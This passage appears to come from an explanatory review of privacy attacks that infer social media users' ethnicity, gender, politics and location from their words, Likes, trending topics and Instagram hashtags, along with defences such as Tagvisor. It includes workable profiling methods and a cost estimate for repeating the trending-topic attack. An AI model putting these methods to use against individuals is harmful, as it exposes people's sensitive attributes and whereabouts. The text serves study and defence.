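Words were much better evidence than surnames for Black users, while surnames were slightly better for Latino users. Combining the two worked better than using either alone for all four groups.

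A single classifier choosing among the four groups was right for 83.7% of users from their words and 84.2% with surnames added, compared with 80.8% for always guessing "white". When Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar balanced the data by repeating users from the smaller groups until all four were equal in size, the two figures were 55.5% and 61.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. The classifier had learned a good deal about ethnicity, but not enough to do much better on the original data than guessing "white" for everyone. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar advise against using it on individuals and recommend it only for estimating the make-up of large groups. Two years later, *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics* (2020) still found no readily available classifier for the most common American ethnic groups, and attributed this to the limits of the public data.

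### Likes, and why pairs are easier

A Facebook Like resembles a hashtag more than an ordinary word does, because many people choose the same item from a shared stock of bands, brands and causes. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, collected the Likes of 58,466 Americans, also volunteers from myPersonality. They made a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering a 1 if the user had liked the item and a 0 if not. They used singular-value decomposition to reduce the columns to 100 components, each representing a pattern of Likes that tend to occur together, and then logistic regression to give each component a weight.

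The AUC was 0.95 for telling Black users from white users and 0.93 for telling men from women. The researchers took gender from users' Facebook profiles and judged ethnicity from the profile pictures of 7,000 users, classing 73% as white, 14% as Black and 13% as neither.

An AUC of 0.95 means that, given one Black user and one white user picked at random, the classifier would tell which is which 95% of the time. It does not mean that the classifier would label 95% of all users correctly. A real attacker has one user at a time and must choose a score threshold, so the accuracy of the labels also depends on the base rate. Suppose that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold midway between the curves then mislabels about 12% of each group. In 1,000 users with the same mix as the sample, the classifier would correctly label 123 of the 140 Black users but would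 also label 89 of the 730 white users as Black, so only 58% of those 212 people would be Black. The other 130 users are neither Black nor white, and they would all be mislabeled because the classifier has only those two labels. Overall, it would be correct for about 76% of the 1,000, compared with 73% for always guessing "white".

Schwartz and colleagues criticise a similar shortcut in personality research, where some studies sort people into high and low scorers on a trait and discard everyone in between. This produces high accuracy, but the classifier is no use on a stranger, because nobody knows in advance whether that person scores in the middle.

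The Likes study is more convincing as evidence that weak signals add up. Fewer than 5% of the users whom Kosinski and colleagues labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group or cause, so the classifier relied on popular items such as "Britney Spears", each only moderately informative. A single random Like made a guess somewhat better than chance, and each further Like improved it by less. Users who avoid obviously related topics can therefore still reveal an attribute through their other Likes.

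### Outspoken users are easier to classify

The choice of test users can also make a classifier look better than it is. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, demonstrated this for political leaning, where earlier studies, including one that Ruths had co-written, reported accuracies above 90%. They trained and tested the same type of classifier separately on three sets of American users:

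| Users | Number | Always guessing the larger party | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors and members of Congress | 397 | 51% | 91% |
| Users who state their leaning in their profile | 1,837 | 53% | 84% |
| Users who discuss politics without stating a leaning | 262 | 60% | 68% |

The gain over the baseline fell from 40 percentage points for politicians to 8 for the least outspoken users. One reason is that these users had few distinctive hashtags. The tag #gop, a nickname for the Republican Party, was the third most common among politicians but only the 482nd among users who stated no leaning.

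To find this last group, Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 random users and looked for tweets with political hashtags that both parties used about equally. Five paid workers then read up to ten such tweets per user, and at least three had to agree on the user's party. Searching for hashtags used mainly by one party would have been simpler, but nearly every Democrat in the test would then have posted a Democratic hashtag, making classification too easy. A test of topic-based inference has the same flaw if it selects users by a topic that reveals the trait being inferred. Only about 3% of the 10,000 users ended up in the final set, so the 68% figure does not cover the great majority, who rarely or never mention politics.

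Classifiers also transferred poorly between politicians and users who stated no political leaning. Training on one group and testing on the other gave accuracies between 54% and 66%.

Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, agreed that earlier accuracies were too high but objected that paid strangers had labelled the hardest group, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may have been errors in the labels. The researchers therefore asked Twitter users to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. These self-reported labels confirmed that ordinary users are much harder to classify. Using political words, a classifier could separate the two extremes with an AUC of 0.79, conservatives from liberals with 0.68, and moderate conservatives from moderate liberals with 0.59. For users who followed four prominent politicians on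 one side and none on the other, the AUC was 0.97.

The same experiments showed, however, that outspoken users can be useful for training, as long as the classifier is tested on ordinary ones. A classifier that learned its political words from the partisan followers had an AUC of 0.77 on surveyed users at the political extremes, nearly as good as the 0.79 from training on those users directly. On the moderates, it scored slightly higher than the directly trained classifier, 0.63 against 0.59.

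The objection applies less to Schwartz and colleagues' result for gender, because they did not choose people who write about being a man or a woman. But their test covers only volunteers who had written at least 1,000 words. For ethnicity, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar measured the effect directly. They trained classifiers on the two older sets with annotators' labels, then tested each one on other users from the same set and on their own surveyed users:

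| Group | 362-user set: AUC on annotators' labels | 362-user set: AUC on survey | 3,380-user set: AUC on annotators' labels | 3,380-user set: AUC on survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.954 | 0.798 | 0.946 | 0.859 |
| Latino | 0.912 | 0.603 | 0.780 | 0.693 |
| Asian | – | – | 0.767 | 0.736 |
| White | 0.928 | 0.700 | 0.892 | 0.765 |

For Latino users in the smaller set, the result fell from nearly perfect to not far above chance. Annotators may have agreed mostly on users who made their ethnicity obvious, or relied on the same stereotypical words that the classifier had learned. Their labels are much less misleading in training than in testing, however. On the surveyed users, a classifier trained on the larger set had an average AUC only 0.02 lower than one trained on survey labels.

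### Uneven errors and missing categories

A classifier's performance can vary widely within an ethnic group. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained separate classifiers to recognise Black users among women and among men, with the same number of people in each. The AUC was 0.858 for women and 0.772 for men. In similar comparisons it was 0.878 for users under 26 and 0.759 for older users, and 0.853 for incomes below $40,000 and 0.770 for higher incomes. The income result matched earlier research, which had linked African-American dialect to men and to people with lower incomes, but the gender result contradicted it. An advertiser who used such a classifier to find Black customers would probably miss more of the men, the older users and those with higher incomes.

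The categories are another source of error. "Asian" combined people of Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern origin, among others. Words about cricket were associated with the group, probably because of users with roots in the Indian subcontinent, but they would hardly help to identify a Chinese American. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar also left out the 153 participants who called themselves multiracial, a larger number than the Asian group. Outside the test, a classifier with four labels would still assign one to each multiracial user, and the published figures exclude the resulting errors.

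The studies by Burger and by Schwartz both used only two gender labels. Burger and colleagues also could not test their classifier on the 53,817 users whose blog profiles gave no gender. These users made up nearly a quarter of the total and are the people an attacker would most want to classify.

Twitter's own classifier also had only two gender labels. In a survey of 109 users, *Gendering algorithms in social media* found that the platform had assigned the wrong gender to nearly 20%.

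## Inferring attributes from public lists of trending topics, 2017

The classifiers described so far had to learn from users with known attributes. In 2017 Georgiou, El Abbadi and Yan pointed out that an attacker who wanted only a user's location could skip this training, because Twitter published separate lists of trending topics for countries and cities. A trending topic is a word, phrase or hashtag that has recently become popular. In a single expansion in 2013, Twitter added lists for more than 130 cities and gave Greece its first lists.

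Georgiou and colleagues give the example of a topic that trends in Athens. An attacker reads the Athens list, searches for the topic, notes who has posted about it, and assumes that they all live in Athens. This requires no training data or analysis of the posts, and it works on people who have switched off location tags and left their profile location empty.

Such a list can contain information that nobody could get from public posts alone. According to X's *Trends Recommendations*, the platform detects trends from the text of posts and from facts about the people who wrote them, including their country, region and city. A platform can have a user's city on record even if the user has never published it. The Athens list names no users, but it summarises where many of them are, and anyone can search for a listed topic to find individuals who posted about it.

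### A live test on 401 cities

Georgiou and colleagues tried the attack on Twitter. For one day they collected the trending topics of 401 cities through the developer API and kept those that trended in only one place. About 300,000 users had mentioned one of these topics, and each was assigned to the city where it was trending.

Of these users, 11.8% (about 35,000) had a public location. From a sample, Georgiou and colleagues estimated that the attack was right 82.33% of the time. They do not give the sample size or say whether someone in a suburb counted as living in the city. But the users were spread over so many cities that always guessing the same one would have been right for only a few per cent of them, so the lists revealed a great deal about location.

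The trending attack covers only people who happen to mention a topic that is trending in a single city, while Cheng and colleagues' classifier had to guess for every test user. The attack's result is therefore not comparable with the 51% of users whom that classifier placed within 100 miles. The attack suits someone who wants many names from one place, but an attacker with a particular target may have to wait until that person mentions a local trend.

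### Users who hide their location

The check left out the other 265,000 or so users. If the attack were right for only 60% of them, its overall success rate would be 63%.

In *Who Tweets with Their Location?*, Sloan and Morgan (2015) collected the profiles of 30 million users who tweeted in April 2015. Although 41.6% had location services switched on, only 3.1% of those who posted anything other than retweets attached coordinates to a tweet in the sample. The rate was almost the same for men (4.2%) and women (4.1%), but only 2.4% for accounts without a recognisable first name. Some of those accounts belong to businesses, and others probably to people who care about their privacy. The difference suggests that users who conceal one attribute tend to conceal others, so a test on users with a public location may include too few of the most cautious people.

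This matters less here than it did for the word-based classifiers. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein found that users with GPS tags were easier to locate mainly because they wrote more, but the trending attack needs only one post. Every user in the test, with or without a public location, had mentioned a topic that was trending in one city. It is still uncertain whether users without a public location were as likely to live in that city as users with one. Someone who has moved abroad and still follows the news from Athens might well leave the location field empty.

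As in Cheng and colleagues' test, errors in the ground truth could make the attack look less accurate than it is. In *"Right Time, Right Place" Health Communication on Twitter*, the state in a user's profile matched the state from GPS 87.69% of the time. Some mismatches may come from business trips, holidays or commuting across a state line. But according to the same study, people who broadcast their location may also be more truthful about it in their profile, so the match rate could be lower among other users.

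### From cities to groups

Twitter's lists gave only a location, but Georgiou and colleagues were also concerned about lists that would reveal more, and had designed one themselves. *Extracting Topics with Focused Communities in Multi-dimensional Social Data*, by Georgiou, El Abbadi and Yan, describes an algorithm that finds the group most interested in a topic. For #FreeJustina, a hashtag supporting an arrested teenager, that group was female Democrats in Boston.

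The algorithm picks a few of a topic's posters at random and describes each by every attribute it has for that person, for example "male, 18, Republican, Los Angeles". It then loosens the description step by step, from Los Angeles to California to the United States, or from male to any gender, until it fits a large enough share of the posters. In an evaluation, people found topics with a surprising group of posters 27% more interesting than topics chosen for popularity alone. The researchers expected marketers to use the results to learn who was discussing their products or a competitor's.

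Only the platform could run this algorithm, because it requires the posters' attributes. An attacker would need only the published list and the minimum share of posters who must belong to a group before the platform labels a topic with that group. Georgiou and colleagues assume that this minimum is public. If it is 70%, a topic with 1,000 posters and the label "male" has at least 700 male posters.

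### Combining several topics

A user who has mentioned several listed topics gives the attacker more to work with. As in the Texan example, naive Bayes multiplies the base rate by a factor for each topic:

P(male | topics 1 to k) ∝ P(male) × P(topic 1 | male) × … × P(topic k | male)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The attacker makes the same calculation for women, then divides both results by their sum so that they add up to one. The list does not contain the probability that a man mentions a topic, but Bayes's rule gives it:

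P(topic | male) = P(male | topic) × P(topic) ÷ P(male)

P(male | topic) is the share of men among the posters. P(topic) is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. If half of all users are men, the base rates cancel too, and only the shares are left. For a user who has mentioned two topics, each with 70% male posters:

P(male | both topics) = 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.84

If 70% of a topic's posters are female, a user who has mentioned it has an estimated 70% probability of being female. The estimate rises to 84% for a user who has mentioned two such topics and 93% for three. A topic with 70% male posters cancels one with 70% female posters, so the estimate for a user who has mentioned one of each is 50%.

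The results change considerably if a platform has unequal numbers of men and women. Suppose two thirds of its users are men. A topic with 70% male posters is then close to the platform average, and posting on two such topics raises the probability that a user is male from 67% to only 73%. Posting on two topics with 70% female posters raises the probability that a user is female from 33% to 92%.

### Related topics

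Multiplying assumes, as in the Texan example, that the topics are independent once the attribute is known. Trending lists often violate this assumption because one match or protest can put several phrases on the list at once.

In an extreme case, the same people post all five hashtags for a football match, and 70% of them are men. The last four hashtags add no information to the first, so the probability that one of these people is male remains 70%. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence five times and estimates the probability at 99%.

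Georgiou and colleagues write that the assumption can hold when the number of topics is large. That seems doubtful for a single user's topics, because the user may return to the same team or cause many times. Each repetition inflates the estimate. An attacker could detect the problem by using the search function to see how many users have mentioned both of two topics. If nearly everyone who posted one also posted the other, the attacker can count them as one topic. According to its help page about trends, X already groups hashtags on the same subject, such as #MondayMotivation and #MotivationMonday.

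### A threshold for violations

The researchers count an inference as a privacy violation when its probability passes their threshold. If the platform has equal numbers of men and women and the threshold is 75%, one topic with 70% male posters does not violate a user's privacy, but two such topics together do. At a threshold of 85%, it takes three. A list is private only if it causes no violations when combined with everything the platform has published before. A topic that was harmless last month can therefore contribute to a violation when the same user mentions another one today.

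Using a single threshold for every attribute is simple, but it doesn't account for the base rate. If one resident in a thousand belongs to a religious minority and a user's topics raise the probability to 60%, the attacker has learned a great deal without crossing a threshold of 75%. If 80% of users share an attribute value, the attacker is above the threshold before reading any posts.

### An error in the published formula

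The formula that Georgiou and colleagues use to count violations has a flaw. For a topic with 70% male posters, it correctly gives a probability of 0.70 that a poster is male. The remaining 0.30 should go to women, but the formula multiplies it by the base rate for women, 0.50, and gets 0.15. The two probabilities add up to only 0.85. In general, if s is the group's share of the posters and b is its base rate, the sum over all values is:

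s + (1 − s) × (1 − b) = 1 − (1 − s) × b

For a city with 1% of all users, a share of 70% makes the probabilities sum to 0.997 instead of 1, so the effect on location is negligible. The effect is much larger for attributes with few values, such as gender and political party. Dividing the probabilities of the other values by 1 − b would correct it.

An attacker who scaled the two results to add up to one would be too confident, estimating 82% instead of 70% after one topic and 96% instead of 84% after two. Georgiou and colleagues instead divide by the actual number of users who have mentioned all the topics. If the topics are independent in the sense above, this gives the right answer when they all point to the same gender, but each topic that points the other way halves the estimate. For a user with three male topics and one female topic, the formula gives a 42% probability of being male instead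 of the correct 84%, so a platform that relied on it would miss the violation.

Dividing by the actual number also makes the estimate too low, instead of too high, when two topics are related, because far more users mention both than independence would predict, which makes the divisor larger. The researchers' counts of violations are therefore uncertain, especially for gender and party.

### Publishing a broader group

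They propose that the platform publish a less specific group whenever the original would cause a violation. It can replace a city with its state or country. For gender, the only broader value is "any gender", which reveals nothing.

The algorithm evaluates each batch of new topics as a whole, because broadening one topic can sometimes make it unnecessary to broaden two others. A batch of about 22 topics has more than three million combinations of topics to broaden or leave alone. To avoid trying them all, the algorithm uses A*, a standard search method. It starts with no changes and broadens one topic at a time. At each step it favours the combination with the lowest score, which depends on how much information the list would lose and how many users would still be exposed. The search is fast but may broaden more than necessary.

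To measure the lost information, Georgiou and colleagues use the number of bits in a group's description:

information = −log₂(probability of the group)

Knowing that a user belongs to a group that includes an eighth of all users provides three bits of information. Broadening the group to include half of all users reduces this by two bits, to one.

They tested the remedy on a 10% sample of all tweets from 39 days in April and May 2014, with a minimum group share of 50% and a threshold of 70%. The average batch involved 8,162 users and caused 213.2 violations. Broadening removed all of them and reduced the information in the batch from 43.1 to 38.37 bits, a loss of 11%. To protect location, the algorithm had to broaden an average of 4.3 topics per batch. Some of the changes were:

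| Topic | Original group | Users in group | Violations | Published group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #OscarTrial | Women in Johannesburg | 1,133 | 345 | Women in South Africa |
| #FreeJustina | Female Democrats in Boston | 51 | 13 | Democrats in Boston |
| Bruins | Men aged 19–22 in Boston | 196 | 58 | Men aged 19–22 |
| #ObamaIn3Words | Male Republicans aged 19–22 in the US | 224 | 76 | Men in the US |

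The drawbacks are small, but the protection is weaker than the figure of zero violations suggests. The test assumes that the attacker knows only the minimum share, 50%, so a single topic can never reach the 70% threshold. The real share is often much higher. Of the 54 people who mentioned #FreeJustina, 51 (94%) belonged to the original group. An attacker could discover this by looking at a few of their public profiles, and one topic would then be enough to reach the threshold. The attacker could also ignore the platform's groups and calculate the topic distribution from public posts, as Zakhary and colleagues did two years later.

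The attributes in the test were partly guesses. Gender and age came from the word-based classifier of Schwartz and colleagues, and party was inferred from which party's official accounts a user replied to most often. The test therefore measures how well the remedy protects these labels, but not how often an attacker would have been right about users' actual attributes.

The algorithm took an average of 39.56 seconds per batch on a laptop, well within the three to four minutes it took to gather one. Georgiou and colleagues estimated that 100,000 users would take about 490 seconds, which is too slow to keep up on a laptop, though a platform would have faster computers. The platform would also have to store every user's past topics and the groups it had published for them. Georgiou's thesis, *Understanding the Real World through the Analysis of User Behavior and Topics*, also considers a program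 that users could run to monitor their own privacy and warn them when necessary.

### City lists on X today

X still publishes trends by city. By default it tailors them to the user, but anyone can choose a specific location instead. Clicking on a trend brings up the posts that contain it. Cities with too few posts have no list. For developers, X's *Trends by WOEID* describes lists for countries, regions and cities, such as New York, Los Angeles, London and Tokyo.

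Repeating the 2017 test would now cost money, but only about $1,600. X charges developers one cent for each request for a list of trends, so fetching 401 city lists every hour for a day would cost about $96. Collecting one post from each of 300,000 users, at half a cent per post, would add $1,500.

X's rules forbid such use of the interface. In its developer agreement, X (2025) prohibits deriving non-public information about individual users, and it allows developers to use location data only to identify the location tagged in a post. In its master licence agreement, X explicitly lists a user's location as an example of what customers must not derive. X's *Restricted use cases* also bans inferring ethnicity, political affiliation, religion and other sensitive attributes. Gender and location are not on that list, but the general ban in the developer agreement covers them when the user has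 not made them public. These agreements apply to developers and customers who obtain data from X. A person using the ordinary app can open the trends for London and read the names of the people posting about them without accepting either agreement.

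## Predicting the exact venue from the hashtags on one post, 2018

The trending attack placed people in a city, but Zhang, Humbert and colleagues (2018), in *Tagvisor*, used the hashtags on a single Instagram post to predict the exact venue it came from, such as a restaurant, park or concert hall. Depending on the city, their predictions were correct for 70% to 76% of posts when the attacker had seen earlier location-tagged posts by the same user, and for 56% to 62% otherwise.

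One of their examples is a post tagged #music, #musicphotography, #soul, #fujifilm, #thephotoladies and #pancakesandwhiskey. None of these tags names a place, but the classifier correctly chose the Highline Ballroom, a music venue in New York. The last two tags suggest how. Pancakes and Whiskey is a website that covered New York concerts in the summer of 2015, in reviews such as *Galactic + High & Mighty Brass Band Fire Up Brookln Bowl*. The Photo Ladies is a collective of women and non-binary photographers whose co-founder also worked with Pancakes and Whiskey, according to Bearded Gentlemen Music's *The Photo Lady of the Hour* (2021). Together the two tags point to a small group of people who photograph concerts in New York, and so to the few venues where they work.

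In another example, the tags #fighton, #trojans, #band and #ftfo led to the University of Southern California, whose teams are called the Trojans. Zhang and colleagues were more concerned with posts like this than with one tagged #statueofliberty, whose author presumably meant to reveal the location.

### A hundred decision trees

The attacker starts with posts that carry both hashtags and a location. Each post becomes a row of ones and zeros labeled with its venue, with a column for every hashtag in the data. The New York data has 8,552 hashtags, so a post with six tags has six ones and 8,546 zeros.

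From these rows the attacker trains a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a venue. The first test might be whether the post has #pancakesandwhiskey, and the next, for posts that do, whether it also has #soul. Training selects the tests that best separate the venues. Each tree normally learns from a different random sample of the posts and chooses each test from a random selection of tags, so the trees make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used 100 trees. Each tree votes for one venue, and the vote shares form a probability distribution over all the venues:

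P(venue | tags) = number of trees that vote for the venue ÷ 100

If 60 trees vote for the Highline Ballroom, 25 for Brooklyn Bowl and 15 for other places, the attacker guesses the Highline Ballroom and puts the probability at 60%.

A decision tree can learn that two tags together point to a venue that neither would identify alone, which naive Bayes can't do because it gives each tag a separate factor. Trees also handle related tags better, because once a tree has tested for one, testing for the others adds little information.

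Zhang and colleagues tried two other classifiers. Gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it, was about 7% less accurate. A support vector machine, which Schwartz and colleagues had used successfully for gender, was right for only 15% of the London posts. Such a poor result may be due more to the settings than to the method, so it is weak evidence that random forests are the best choice.

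### With and without the user's earlier posts

The researchers used about 239,000 Instagram posts from the second half of 2015, by some 6,500 users in New York, Los Angeles and London. They linked Instagram's locations to Foursquare, which lists places by name and category, so that each post had a named venue and not just coordinates.

The researchers tested two attackers. The first has already seen some of the target's posts with their locations. To simulate this, the researchers trained on a random 80% of the posts and tested on the other 20%, so most users had posts in both sets. The second attacker has seen no posts by the target with a location, so the researchers split the data by user and tested only on people absent from the training set. They repeated each split ten times and averaged the results. The baseline ignores the tags and always guesses the venue with the most posts.

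| City | Venues | Baseline | Without the user's earlier posts | With the user's earlier posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 498 | 5.3% | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Los Angeles | 268 | 4.8% | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| London | 141 | 5.1% | 61.7% | 76.1% |
| All three together | 907 | 4.5% | 56.0% | 71.2% |

Even the second attacker was right more than ten times as often as the baseline. Wrong guesses also tended to be near the real venue. Zhang and colleagues measured this by averaging the distances from each venue to the real one, weighted by the venue's share of the votes. In New York this expected distance was 0.9 km for the first attacker and 1.3 km for the second, compared with 4.2 km for the baseline. It was greater in Los Angeles, at 1.9 and 3.0 km, because the venues there are further apart.

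The researchers attribute New York's lower accuracy partly to its larger number of venues, but the number of venues can't matter very much, because the first attacker was still right 71.2% of the time when choosing among all 907. The average of the three separate results, weighted by the number of posts, is 72.2%, so not knowing the city lowered the attacker's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Many posts probably carry a tag that identifies the city. *Language in Our Time* (Zhang, 2019), a follow-up study of Instagram users in the same cities, found that #nyc was the most common tag in New York. When the classifier chose the wrong city, however, its guess was very far from the true venue, which raised the first attacker's expected distance to 211 km.

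Earlier posts by the target made much more difference, between 14 and 16 percentage points. If someone always adds #legday at one particular gym, the first attacker can learn the habit, while the second knows only where other people use the tag. Some of the advantage may instead come from near-duplicate posts. A person who uploads five photographs of one concert with the same tags will probably have some of them in the training data and others in the test data, so the classifier only has to match them.

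The second attacker's 56% to 62% is therefore the better estimate for someone who never shares a location. It may still be too high, because all the test users often shared theirs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this bias but reply that posts without a location carry about as many hashtags as posts with one. A similar number of hashtags does not show that the tags are equally revealing.

### The number of tags

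To see how many tags an attacker needs, the researchers grouped the test posts by their number of tags and calculated the average share of votes for the correct venue. One tag was weak evidence, but with two, the first attacker's average rose by more than 40% in every city. Both attackers did best at around seven tags. With more than seven, the first attacker's results declined slightly in London and stayed level elsewhere, while the second attacker's got worse.

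Suppose a woman adds the same fifteen tags to all her posts, among them #coffee, #brooklyn and #vinyl, and usually posts from one record shop. An attacker who has her earlier posts can learn that this set of tags goes with that shop. Without them, the attacker knows only where other people use each tag, so some of the classifier's trees vote for cafés, others for bars, and others for the wrong record shop. Zhang and colleagues give much the same explanation, that additional tags confuse a classifier with no information about the user's past.

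Another possible reason is that people who write twenty tags differ from people who write three. Those who write twenty may be trying to attract followers with popular tags that have little to do with where they are. Grouping posts by number of tags cannot separate the two explanations, but adding tags to the same post one at a time and recording how the votes change could.

Business Today's *No more 'hashtag stuffing'* (2025) reported that Instagram lowered its limit from 30 hashtags per post to five in December 2025. Users can therefore no longer write seven tags, or the long lists that misled the second attacker, but they can still write more than the single tag that was weak evidence. Instagram also advised people to choose a few targeted tags over many generic ones, according to a statement quoted by Social Media Today. Anyone who follows this advice may be easier to locate, because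 generic tags such as #love reveal the least about a venue.

### Posts, people and places left out of the test

The accuracy figures apply to a selected part of Instagram. The researchers removed:

- venues with fewer than 50 posts;
- users with fewer than 20 located posts in the city;
- the tenth of users with the most followers, to exclude celebrities, and the tenth with the fewest, to exclude bots;
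- hashtags that occurred fewer than 20 times in the city.

The first filter probably matters most. New York has far more than 498 places to post from, and the classifier will be wrong about every post from a place not on its list. If half of a person's posts came from unlisted places, the second attacker's 56% would fall to 28%. Zhang and colleagues needed the filter because a classifier must have enough examples of each venue to learn from. A real attacker would also have too few examples of some venues, but could not exclude the posts made there.

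The second filter excludes most short-term visitors and people who rarely share a location. The remaining users averaged about 37 posts each in six months.

It is harder to tell which way the hashtag filter affects the results. In about five years of posts by 25,735 New York users, Zhang's follow-up study found about 4.1 million different tags, most of them used by only a few people. A tag shared by three friends who always meet in the same bar would be excellent evidence, but an attacker will often see a rare tag for the first time on the post they are trying to locate.

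The accuracy figures must also exclude posts without hashtags, which made up about 40% of posts in the three cities. Guessing the busiest venue for those posts would have been right 5% of the time, so even if every other guess had been correct, overall accuracy in New York would have been only 62%, below the reported 70%. The attack works only on posts with hashtags, which made up 46% of a wider sample of Instagram posts. It also covers some places better than others. Zhang found that people used fewer hashtags in bars and offices than their number of visits would suggest, and more in outdoor places such as parks.

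The training and test posts came from the same six months, so the test doesn't show how quickly the classifier would go out of date. It could happen fast, since more than 10% of hashtags in the follow-up study changed their meaning considerably from one year to the next. Tags used mainly by a few people were the most prone to change. Such tags, like #thephotoladies, are also among the most useful to an attacker.

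### The location of a post and the location of its author

The classifier predicts the venue of one post. If a tourist from Ohio posts from the Highline Ballroom, the prediction is correct if the classifier picks the Highline Ballroom, even though this doesn't show that the tourist lives in Ohio. Later work often describes the result as if it concerned where people live. Zakhary and colleagues cite the 70% to 76% as the accuracy of inferring "a user's location". *An analysis of Privacy and Group Fairness issues* (Rahman, 2023), a thesis by one of the Tagvisor researchers, also summarises the attack as inferring a user's location.

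*On the Accuracy of Hyper-local Geotagging of Social Media Content* (2014) points out that locating users and locating posts are related problems with different biases. Predictions of a user's home also usually go no further than the city, so the 76% for London can't be compared with Cheng and colleagues' results for homes. An attacker might be able to work out a user's home from the venues of many posts, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. For some purposes the venue is more sensitive than the home, as in their example of a post that reveals its author is in a hospital.

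Even a correct venue may not be where the user was when posting. *Changes in Twitter geolocations* (2021) warns that users choose the place attached to a tweet and may not have sent it from there. The same is probably true of Instagram. The third most common tag among the New York users in Zhang's follow-up study was #tbt ("throwback Thursday"), which marks an old photograph.

### Hiding, replacing and generalising tags

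Zhang and colleagues also designed a defence called Tagvisor, which would run on the user's device. Before the user publishes a post, Tagvisor applies the attacker's classifier to the hashtags. If the classifier predicts the correct venue, Tagvisor looks for other sets of hashtags that mislead it and recommends the set closest in meaning to the original.

It can change the tags in three ways. Hiding deletes some of them. Replacing exchanges a tag for one with a similar meaning. Generalising exchanges the name of a place for its category, so that Harrods becomes "department store" or simply "shop". (Zakhary and colleagues illustrate generalising with #WillisTower becoming #Chicago, but Tagvisor moves up a list of categories, not a map.)

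To compare meanings, Tagvisor uses word2vec, a method that represents each tag by a list of numbers, here 100 of them, called a vector. Tags that people often use together get similar vectors. The program averages the vectors of all the tags on a post, and the loss of meaning is the distance between the average before the change and the average after it:

loss = ‖average of the original vectors − average of the new vectors‖

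A post with many tags loses less of its meaning when one is replaced. Replacing one tag out of ten moves the average by only a tenth of the distance between the old tag and the new one, while replacing a post's only tag moves it by the full distance.

The number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of tags. The researchers allowed two substitutes for each tag, so each tag could stay the same or change in two ways, and a post with n tags had 3ⁿ − 1 altered versions. That is 26 versions for three tags and 59,048 for ten. If Tagvisor changes at most two tags, a post with ten has only 200 altered versions. With this limit, a search that included all three methods took about a second on a laptop.

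In New York, against the attacker who knew the user's earlier posts, hiding or replacing two tags reduced accuracy to below 20%, even on posts with ten tags. When Tagvisor picked the best change for each post, accuracy was 21% with one altered tag and 3.8% with two. The latter is below the baseline of 5.3%, which is possible because Tagvisor uses the real venue to choose changes that make the classifier miss it, while a guess is sometimes right. Replacing was the best method in 85% of cases, hiding in 14% and generalising in 1%. Generalising did poorly because few tags are place names and because it required changing more tags for the same protection.

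Tagvisor was tested against the same classifier it uses, and an attacker with a different classifier might not make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues argue that the altered posts are useless for training because they carry no location, but an attacker could run Tagvisor on other people's located posts and train on the results. In the setting they tested, Tagvisor also requires only that the classifier's first guess be wrong, so the real venue may still come second in the vote, or the first guess may be the venue next door.

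Word2vec is also an imperfect guide to what a user wants to express. In Zhang's follow-up study, the tags closest to #sushi included #sashimi, which might do as a substitute, but the tags closest to #family included #aunt and #father. A substitute for #thephotoladies would not reach the photographers who follow that tag. The researchers recognised that their measure would not suit everyone's purposes and left it to future work to test whether people would accept the suggestions.

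Changing the tags also leaves the photograph unchanged. Tagvisor's designers left images out, but multimodal language models can now use both pictures and text. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested such models on photographs from Korea. Vague captions, such as one mentioning a convenience store near a subway, helped some models and misled others. When captions contained explicit clues, the best models located more than 45% of the photographs to within a kilometre. In an example from *GeoCloak* (2026), a model located a photograph in Abidjan with no error, but answered Bucharest, 5,243 km away, after the researchers edited one visual clue. A user who wants to hide a venue may therefore have to change both the tags and the picture.

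Zakhary and colleagues object to any method that requires people to change what they write, and they proposed adding decoy posts instead.

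## Averaging topics into a profile of location, gender and ethnicity, 2019

Zakhary and colleagues wanted to defeat an attack that estimates a user's gender and ethnicity as well as location. The attacker finds out who else posts about each of the user's topics and averages the results into a single profile. This attack uses everything the user has posted, while Tagvisor's attacker looked at one post at a time.

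### From topics to an averaged profile

Zakhary and colleagues describe an attacker who can see only public posts. The attacker lists every topic the target has posted about and collects other people's posts on those topics. A classifier estimates each poster's gender, ethnicity and political leaning from the wording of the post, and location tags show which state some of the posts came from. The attacker then counts the posts to get a distribution of each attribute for each topic.

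The attacker then averages these distributions over all of the target's topics:

estimated share of a value = [sum, over the user's topics, of (posts on the topic by people with that value ÷ all posts on the topic)] ÷ number of topics

Suppose a user has posted about three topics, and women wrote 90%, 80% and 70% of the posts on them. The average is 80% female and 20% male, so the attacker guesses that the user is a woman.

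Because the formula divides by the number of posts on a topic, every topic has the same weight. In the 2017 data, #hot occurred 7,478 times and #actor 725 times, but each would count equally towards a user's profile. A topic also counts only once, however often the user posts about it, whereas Cheng and colleagues counted every repetition of a word. Otherwise, the formula is very close to their 2010 sum of city shares, because dividing a total by the number of topics doesn't change which value comes first.

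Zakhary and colleagues treat the average as a probability, so that 80% female means an 80% chance that the user is a woman. But ten unrelated topics that each have 80% female posters are much stronger evidence than one such topic, and the average is 80% in both cases.

### A lead over the k-th value

The attack succeeds if the highest share leads the k-th highest by more than a set margin, 10 percentage points by default. The user chooses k, the number of values she wants to hide among. For gender, k is 2. If the average shares are 80% and 20%, the lead is 60 points and the attack succeeds at the default margin.

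For location, Zakhary and colleagues mostly set k to 3. The attack succeeds if a user's profile is 60% New York, 20% Illinois and 10% California, because New York leads the third state by 50 points. It fails if the shares are 30%, 27% and 22%, where the lead is only 8 points.

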